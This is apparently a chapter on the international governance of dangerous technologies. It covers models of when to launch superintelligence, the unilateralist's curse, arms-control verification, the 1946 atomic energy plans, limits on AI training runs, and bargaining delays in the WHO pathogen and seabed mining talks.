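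Parties can delay a launch without giving it up, and waiting may make the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than ordinary deaths add, so very slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch sooner. Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after about three years, when the risk has fallen to around 10 per cent. If safety work removes only a twentieth of the risk each year, launching immediately at 20 per cent is best under the same formula, because too many people would die while waiting for too little improvement.

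More elaborate versions distinguish the time before anyone can build a superintelligence from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it. In many cases the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as Bostrom puts it. The plan requires a developer or a group of governments that is able to stop just before gaining the benefits of deployment. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone.

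The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose by an early launch, and many of them would not live to see a late one. Someone young, healthy and comfortable can wait for better odds. A government with an ageing population could therefore favour an earlier date than one with a younger population, even if the two governments agreed on the technical facts.

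### Whether future generations count

Bostrom's calculation covers only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a loss central to the idea of existential risk. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the original plan included an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but this is now left for future work that may never happen.

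A rough count of lives suggests how much this omission matters. If superintelligence would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, a ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, we would need the delay to lower the chance of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points for it to save more lives than it lost. If we also count future people, and there might be a hundred times as many of them, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they reduced existential risk and future people count.

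The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper called its calculation almost irrelevant to policy and predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway. The reply was that the ethical view behind the calculation is only one component of a more plausible ethics, and that it is still useful to know what this component implies. That seems a fair description of the paper. In practice, governments give far more weight to living citizens than to people who may exist in a thousand years, so the calculation may describe how some of them will reason, whether or not they should.

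Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the risk a party will accept. In Jones's model, it lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. The model counts the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, and a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

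Jones acknowledges two important omissions in the model. It treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people would say it is worse. It also leaves out work to make AI safer, and Jones notes that it may be best to delay until such work has reduced the risk. Houlden's extension of the model (2024) adds the option of a pause, and pausing is the best choice in some cases when the model is run with the corrected code Houlden released in 2025.

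### When speed is a form of safety

So far we have assumed that a world without AI has no extinction risk. If it does have some, halting technological progress leaves people exposed to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this point in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of a catastrophe.

State risk comes from living with a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from developing something new. The danger that existing nuclear weapons will be used is a state risk. Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year until better technology ends it. If that takes 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent. Going through the same stages of development twice as fast cuts it to 4.9 per cent.

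Growth can also make societies more willing to pay for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a sensible government might at first let risk rise, then spend so heavily on safety that the risk falls. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve some economists have used to describe pollution. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is above 1. At lower values, people still want more consumption so much that the risk never falls fast enough.

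In one simulation, existential risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall after about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. The parameters are illustrative, but the small effect suggests that a general speed-up would not be worth much if it made people less careful on even one dangerous project.

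The argument depends on several conditions:

- **Risk must eventually fall towards zero.** Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed.
- **Safety must keep pace.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. Enough acceleration then reduces the chance of survival to zero.
- **Hurrying must not make development itself much more dangerous.** If two risky experiments are as dangerous together as they are one after the other, speed makes no difference to transition risk. If they are more dangerous together, going faster adds risk unless better safety policy makes up for it.
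- **Governments must respond reasonably well.** A severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse the result.

A race to build AI is likely to break at least two of these conditions. It speeds up one technology ahead of the others, and developers move faster partly by cutting precautions. General economic growth, or faster progress on vaccines, fits the argument much better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument is not a case against regulating the use of risky technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer.

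In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the growth rate that minimises risk as typically positive and possibly high. A society below that rate can gain both consumption and safety by growing faster. Some readers have taken this as a general case against caution. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes the revision's warning that faster growth can raise transition risk, but treats it as a narrow exception and concludes that risk "is outrun". The revision leaves the effect of faster growth on transition risk ambiguous, and transition risk may be most of the danger from a new and poorly understood technology.

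### How the most optimistic party decides for everyone

People can disagree in good faith about how much risk the gains are worth, and with many technologies any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) examines groups in which every member wants what is best for all and any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on its own judgement, the group takes such steps more often than it should, because the member with the most favourable opinion of a step decides whether it happens. A later version of the paper appeared in *Social Epistemology* in 2016.

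*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a problem that arises at auctions. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a laboratory that is the only one to think an experiment is safe should ask why nobody else has run it.

Suppose ten actors are considering a harmful step and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty actors it would be 64 per cent. These figures assume that nobody is reckless or selfish, and the chance is higher if some actors also expect private gains from the step.

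As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages actors from going ahead without the others. Actors could follow it by discussing the evidence and trying to reach a shared view. An actor that can't consult the others could instead consider that its own decision to go ahead matters only if they have all held back. The group could also accept the result of a vote or the decision of a common authority.

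All of these would also block some good steps. The table below compares voting rules for ten actors, each with an assumed 5 per cent chance of approving a harmful step and a 60 per cent chance of approving a beneficial one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Six | Less than 0.001% | 63% |
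| All ten | Practically zero | 0.6% |

On these assumptions, requiring a second approval removes most of the danger and blocks almost no progress, while giving everyone a veto blocks nearly all progress. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the judgements are independent. Experts who read the same studies, or companies under the same commercial pressure, tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same judgement, a second approval would add no protection, because the chance of the harmful step would be 5 per cent under every rule.

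*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay against the principle of conformity, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. Many people who brought about valuable changes did so against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but it is a weaker objection in the case of existential risks. A society can recover from wrongly delaying a useful technology, even though some people die because of the delay, but it cannot recover from extinction.

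### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

In the examples above, one actor can cause the harm, but sometimes the danger comes from everyone's combined actions and nobody knows how much restraint is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this situation with students in Germany.

The students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 chips and could give any number of them to a common fund, after announcing nonbinding pledges. Ten of a player's chips cost 10 cents each to give up and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the fund paid 5 cents to every player. If the group gave fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, each player lost €15.

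When everyone knew that the threshold was 150, the game was a coordination game. A player whose share was 15 chips paid €6, received €7.50 back from the fund and avoided the loss. If contributions were set to total exactly 150, nobody gained by holding back a chip, since saving at most €1 would cost that player €15.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once the group had given 100, each further chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 but was worth only 20 cents to the player who gave it, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the fund, while it was worth €2 to the ten players together. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma, although the average threshold was still 150 and the loss was the same.

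The students behaved much as this analysis predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds. Groups facing a narrow range often stayed on the safe side, while those facing a wide range almost always crossed the threshold. Narrowing the range made hardly any difference unless it was enough to turn the game back into one of coordination.

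Laboratory games in which students play for a few euros can show how a change in incentives affects behaviour when everything else stays the same, but not how often governments would avoid a real catastrophe. Governments deal with each other for decades, can reward or punish one another, and answer to voters and companies. They also differ greatly in wealth and power, whereas the players were equal. Governments risk losing their countries rather than €15, so fear might restrain them more than it restrained the players.

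The experiment was easier in one respect than the problem AI poses. The players might not know the threshold, but they all knew the range and the odds. Governments have not agreed on a range for the level of AI capability at which control might fail, and some doubt that such a threshold exists. A joint scientific panel might narrow that disagreement, but it could not tell governments how much a longer life is worth or how much weight to give people not yet born.

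## When one technology is both the weapon and the benefit

Even if governments agreed on how much risk to accept, each would need a way to check whether the others were keeping to the limit. This is harder with a dual-use technology, because a rival can prepare a weapon inside a programme that looks peaceful. But states have agreed limits on missiles, warships and chemical weapons, even though almost every technology is dual-use to some degree. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, tries to explain why some attempts to agree such limits succeed and others fail.

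### What inspectors need to see and what states will show them

Their explanation rests on two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both uses are developed in the same way, where states deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

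Suppose two countries ban armed drones but keep commercial ones. Factories for the two kinds look much alike from a satellite, so inspectors have to go inside. There they may learn how the host country makes its other military drones, which would help their own government choose targets in a war or sabotage production. They may also learn trade secrets, such as the design of an advanced power system. The more widely the host uses drones, the more of these secrets the inspectors will see. The host therefore restricts their access, and the other country can no longer be sure that the host isn't cheating.

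Inspections can work only if the least access that would reveal cheating is no more than the most a country will tolerate. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and countries tolerate less when the technology is widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two conditions a "dead zone" for arms control. The table gives examples of technologies that meet both conditions, only one of them, or neither.

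| | Easy to tell military from civilian uses | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range rockets after 1970: limits, with a mix of checks | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: limits, checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: proposals but no agreement |

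Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, from early firearms to lasers, and counted 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral. Of the five episodes in the dead zone, only the one involving biological weapons led to an agreement, which had no provisions for verification.

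These totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same two researchers classified the technologies and judged the results. They also count motor vehicles as a success in the dead zone, though they list no attempt at an agreement on them. Better evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals.

Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit missiles. In 1964 the two countries discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American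 intelligence could now distinguish them, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the countries agreed on limits. Better satellites and a more equal balance of forces also helped, but a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the improved ability to distinguish them to differences between the rockets themselves.

Arms control in space became harder after the 1960s. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections, because American officials were confident that they could recognise a weapon in orbit. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Satellites had also become important to ordinary military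 operations and to commerce. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the same governments accepted highly intrusive inspections of missiles in 1987.

The gains from a technology tempt states to go ahead with it. As the technology spreads through the economy and the armed forces, it also makes inspections harder to accept. But Vaynman and Volpe deliberately don't consider differences in how much states want an agreement. A government that feared extinction might give inspectors far more access than one that only wanted to save money on weapons. The closest historical test came in 1946, when governments first considered what to do about atomic energy.

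### The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan to control the technology. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented their plan and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

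The consultants first looked for a workable system of inspection, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. Peaceful and military programmes followed nearly the same path, so inspectors would have to judge what each activity was for. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. The scientists best qualified for this work would find it dreary. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could hardly look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Any country that suspected its neighbours would also have a reason to start secret work itself.

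Instead, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, in time, generate power under licence. The fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with other material that made it unsuitable for bombs. If atomic power developed on a large scale, the consultants expected about half of it to come from the Authority's plants, with the other half open to competition.

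The cleverest part of the plan was how it handled inspection. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, inspectors would no longer need to know what anybody else's mine was for, because, in the consultants' words, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". Inspectors could then identify forbidden mining even though mining for power and mining for bombs look the same. This worked only because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

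A country could still have cheated by seizing the Authority's plants on its territory, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world to stop any one country gaining too much this way. A seizure would also give other countries a clear warning and time to respond. Denaturing, which was supposed to make the licensed reactors safe, protected less than the consultants thought. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that making such fuel useless for weapons is not technically possible.

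### Three proposals in four months

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. In the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and said no country should be able to escape it by using its veto in the UN Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

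| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous activities** | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| **American bombs** | Production stops at some later stage | The United States disposes of them once controls work | All bombs destroyed within three months |
| **Violations** | Other countries get early warning and respond | International punishment without a veto | Punishment under each country's own law, and the veto stays |

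According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the period, the United States wanted working controls before it reduced its arsenal, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. Neither side gave way. The Commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their atomic programmes during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

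### Why the talks failed

There are reasons to blame Baruch. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace pointed out that abolishing the veto meant little, since once a country had broken the treaty, the other signatories could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Baruch had also stressed the clause's importance to the American public so strongly that it became hard to compromise.

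But the plan's worst problem for the Soviet Union predated Baruch's changes. Both American versions started with a survey of raw materials and let the United States keep its bombs until much later. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits early on, and the Americans could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information. Barnard and colleagues had assured American readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, their country would "at all times be in a favorable position", which could hardly have reassured a Soviet reader. Gromyko's proposal was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, long before it could be confident that nobody was secretly building more.

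Mistrust made agreement harder. The former allies were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the United States had discovered Soviet atomic spies. Yet it is doubtful that either government wanted an agreement enough to reach one. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Many officials in Washington expected the United States to keep its atomic monopoly for years and were not very worried about an arms race.

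The most convincing explanation for the failure is that there were no terms both sides could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Inspectors would have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit, and openness might have weakened Stalin's regime. This explanation is hard to separate from mistrust, which was part of the reason the acceptable terms did not overlap. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They doubt that better policymaking would have been enough, and think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know less about Soviet decisions than about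 American ones.

The failure of 1946 exposes a gap in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. They put nuclear technology among the cases where states can overcome the inspection problem, because it has few uses outside weapons and energy. Their table lists 1945 to 2020 as one success because of the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the 1946 failure isn't counted separately. The Soviet Union rejected inspections mainly because it was weaker and had no bomb. A country's vulnerability can reduce the access it will give inspectors as much as a technology's wide use can.

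### Mirror life and the advantage of having little to lose

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Nobody has made any. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread with few natural enemies. Some of them had been interested in creating mirror cells. They recommended that researchers not try to make mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed the danger was not real.

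Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Much of the disagreement since then has been about how far short of a living cell research should stop. Some scientists would like to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because it could produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Others think this comes too close to making an organism. At the end of 2025, restraint still depended on scientists and funders, and no treaty required it.

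Restraint was probably easier because scientists had to give up little. Chemists can already make many useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and the scientists who issued the warning did not ask them to stop. The argument over ribosomes supports this, since it concerns the research with the most obvious benefits. But restraint could also have been easier because mirror bacteria seemed at least a decade away, few laboratories had worked towards them and no government was racing to make them first. We can't tell from this case how much each of these facts mattered. A ban would also be simpler to check than one on ordinary biological weapons in one respect, because no legitimate programme would be making mirror bacteria, so inspectors who found a programme making them would not have to work out its purpose.

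### Where AI falls

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the dead zone and predicted that efforts to control it would meet insurmountable challenges. Military and civilian AI systems are likely to look the same from outside, and any signs of their purpose may be hidden in their code. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how the systems work, and could learn about many other weapons and products by doing so.

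Events since then mostly support this classification. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell general-purpose AI to civilians. Rendall and colleagues (2026) note that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI, so an inspector who studied a company's systems might also learn how it was developing the next ones. AI's capabilities are also so hard to measure that even full access to a system might not show whether it was dangerous.

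However, the prediction goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's evidence, which excludes technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance, such as microprocessors and electricity. AI is often used in this way. They explain that states have little to gain from mutual restraint over these technologies, but states have more to gain when a technology might cause human extinction.

Another factor in their theory is whether inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, but this is not the most important distinction for preventing a loss of control. A civilian company could build an uncontrollable superintelligence, so an agreement to prevent this would have to separate the most dangerous projects from the rest, whoever ran them. One approach is to control the largest training runs, the huge computations that produce new AI models. Governments could allow these only at licensed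 sites and treat any other run above a certain size as a violation, whatever its purpose. This would apply the reasoning behind the uranium monopoly to computing power.

Such a rule would change AI's position on both of Vaynman and Volpe's variables. The largest training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than most uses of AI. If developers kept these runs in separate facilities, inspectors could concentrate on a few sites and leave hospitals, banks and most military systems alone. At present, though, the same data centres can train new models and run finished ones for customers, so developers would have to separate the two deliberately. Inspectors would also need technical ways to confirm what the chips were doing.

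AI would still be harder to control than uranium was. The largest training runs often produce the models that people most want to use, so restricting them would sacrifice far more benefit than a ban on private research into atomic explosives. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which further advances in AI stop being useful. The temptation to cheat could therefore last much longer.

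Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, since harmful actions are easier to observe than hidden capabilities. They admit that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterward may be good enough for some cyberattacks, but not for an existential catastrophe.

A limit on training runs would also need regular revision. Better methods let developers get the same capabilities from less computing power, so a limit that caught only a few exceptional projects one year might miss dangerous ones the next. Lowering it would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection and push AI back towards the dead zone. Barnard and colleagues also expected the line between safe and dangerous atomic work to keep moving, so they wanted the Authority to do its own research to know where the line was.

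## How dividing future gains can block an agreement or make one possible

Before inspectors can check a limit on a dangerous technology, governments have to agree on how much each gives up and what share of the gains each gets. They can fail to agree even when all of them would prefer any of several agreements to none, because each holds out for the one that suits it best. The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game leave this problem out because they contain only one way to cooperate.

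James Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that in nearly every attempt at international cooperation, the parties must first bargain over which agreement to make and then enforce it. Governments that care more about the future find agreements easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms.

### Why patient governments can take longer to agree

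In Fearon's model, two states prefer different agreements, though either agreement would be better for both than none. Both hold out until one concedes, and the lack of cooperation hurts both in the meantime. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state can gain by cheating until the other notices and stops cooperating for good.

Suppose an agreement brings a total benefit of 1 a year. State 1 gets x of this under the agreement it prefers and y under the other, and State 2 gets the rest. Having no agreement costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If neither concedes at once, the average wait is

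(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Now take a state that gets z a year from the agreement, would get a by cheating, and would lose c a year if cooperation ended. It will keep the agreement if the other state would notice cheating within

(1/r) × ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas divide by r, so a lower discount rate lengthens both times. The table uses an example of Fearon's in which each state wants the whole benefit and having no agreement costs each of them 5 a year. It also assumes that cheating would bring 20 a year.

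| Discount rate | Longest time cheating can go unnoticed before the agreement fails | Average wait for an agreement | Chance of agreeing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 11.2 years | 5 years | 18% |

A patient government gives more weight to the many years it would enjoy better terms, and loses less by waiting another year for them.

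In this model, greater danger increases the losses from a stalemate and makes the states settle sooner, while a greater opportunity makes them wait longer. Suppose the benefit grows from 1 to 10 a year while each state still loses 5 a year during the stalemate. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average wait rises from one year to ten. If the states were arguing only about who gets 60 per cent of the larger benefit and who gets 40, the average wait would be about 13 months. A large benefit therefore causes long delays only when the states' demands are also far apart.

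The model's biggest simplification is that the states can't compromise between the two agreements. In models where states can propose any division and know everything about each other, they typically agree at once. Standoffs can return when each state is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is a believable way for a state to show that it can do without one. The model also omits a pressure to settle in negotiations among many states, where the others may make an agreement without a state that holds out too long.

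Fearon's historical examples fit the theory reasonably well. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' congressional authority expired. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to endure a costly arms race until the other side backed down. He doesn't test the main prediction systematically, because discount rates are very hard to measure. Border disputes do drag on for decades while short-term currency agreements close quickly, but the two kinds of negotiation differ in many ways besides how long the terms will last.

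Fearon also warns against generalizing too much from the negotiations that take place. Governments that expect any agreement to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, so cases where enforcement looked hopeless are mostly missing from the record of serious talks.

### Pathogens now, vaccines later

In May 2025, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. They could finish it only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Countries can't sign the Agreement until the annex is complete, an arrangement that *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) describes as uncommon in international law. The Agreement will then need 60 ratifications. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and extended the talks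 by up to a year, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Under the proposed exchange, a country that detects a dangerous pathogen would supply samples and genetic sequences and get a share of whatever companies make with them. Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement puts the two halves of this exchange "on an equal footing". In July 2026, the Africa Group and the European Union each proposed a way to carry out the exchange. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) and *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compare the two proposals.

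| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the data stay** | With the country or region that provides them; users run their analysis there and take away only the results | In existing databases that accept common rules |
| **Who gets access** | Users who register and accept the terms | It depends on how openly the provider chooses to share |
| **What manufacturers owe** | A contract with WHO to donate 10 per cent of their products and sell another 10 per cent at cost | Binding duties that vary with the type of user and the stage of the emergency |
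| **Critics' main objection** | It could slow down research | It leaves a way to get data without sharing any benefits |

Many developing countries want companies to accept their obligations before they get access to pathogens. More than 80 states submitted draft contracts for this purpose in December 2025. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that the annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens while letting users decide whether to share benefits. Pakistan's delegate said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

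The European Union and other industrialised countries accept binding contracts in principle but object to imposing the full obligations on everyone from the earliest stage of research. They say this would burden small companies and encourage scientists to get their data elsewhere. A presentation on the hybrid model, *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), stresses that no country would have to share openly.

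The two sides also disagree about which outbreaks the annex should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an organisation close to developing countries, reports that some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, without promising vaccines during such an emergency. The gap has narrowed a little. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports limited acceptance, particularly from the European Union, of some benefit-sharing in these smaller emergencies.

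Fearon's theory explains part of the delay. The rules could last for decades, which gives governments a reason to hold out for better terms, and in most months no new pandemic begins, so another round of talks seems to carry little risk. South Africa's delegate said in May 2026 that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex. It locks in failure". A government that expected to live with the terms for a long time would reason this way.

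Countries negotiating over virus samples and vaccines also disagree about whether the bargain will be kept. A country gives up most of its leverage when it sends out a sample. The vaccines come months later, when the countries that make them also want them for their own people. If recipients must sign a contract before they get the sample, the country that provided it has a commitment to rely on after its leverage has gone.

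Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, would use market access as leverage instead. It points out that companies can often get genetic sequences without using WHO's system, so they may have little reason to accept its conditions. It wants governments to require any manufacturer that seeks to register or sell pandemic products to sign a binding agreement with WHO. Governments could still control access to their markets after companies had obtained a sample or its sequence. The proposal's weakness is that governments with large markets would have to enforce the rule against their own manufacturers during an emergency.

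### Wealth on the seabed

Parts of the deep seabed are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain cobalt, nickel and other metals. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. Part XI provided for an International Seabed Authority to control mining there and share the proceeds. President Reagan refused to sign because of Part XI. Most other industrialised countries signed but put off ratifying.

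The standoff lasted until July 1994, when the UN General Assembly adopted new terms by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The table shows what changed, based on *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994).

| Issue | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Mining companies had to transfer it to developing countries and to the Authority's own mining company | No compulsory transfer, only a general duty on states to help |
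| **Production** | The Authority could limit it | The limits no longer apply |
| **Access** | The Authority could choose among qualified applicants | First come, first served |
| **Voting** | No guaranteed seat for the United States on the Authority's council | A guaranteed seat for the largest economy, and power for small groups of interested states to block many decisions |

Oxman attributes the urgency of the final talks to a deadline. By 1993 it was clear that enough countries, most of them developing ones, would ratify the Convention for it to take effect by the end of 1994. Developing countries faced the prospect of a seabed system without the countries most able to fund it or to mine, while industrialised countries faced one whose rules they disliked. Both sides suddenly had more to lose by waiting, as in the Kennedy Round.

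The concessions had probably also become easier to make. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) refers to the "prolonged delay" in commercial mining. Developing countries were giving up claims to wealth that mining had not yet produced, at a time when many governments were turning towards markets. This suggests that expected gains can stop blocking an agreement when people no longer expect them soon, but governments can't count on that happening with AI.

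The United States, whose objections did most to shape the new terms, signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified the Convention. Commercial mining has still not begun. The Authority has worked on a mining code since 2014, and its council again failed to finish it in July 2026. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), the unresolved questions include how to share the proceeds, and the council will return to them in March 2027. So far, 45 countries have called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

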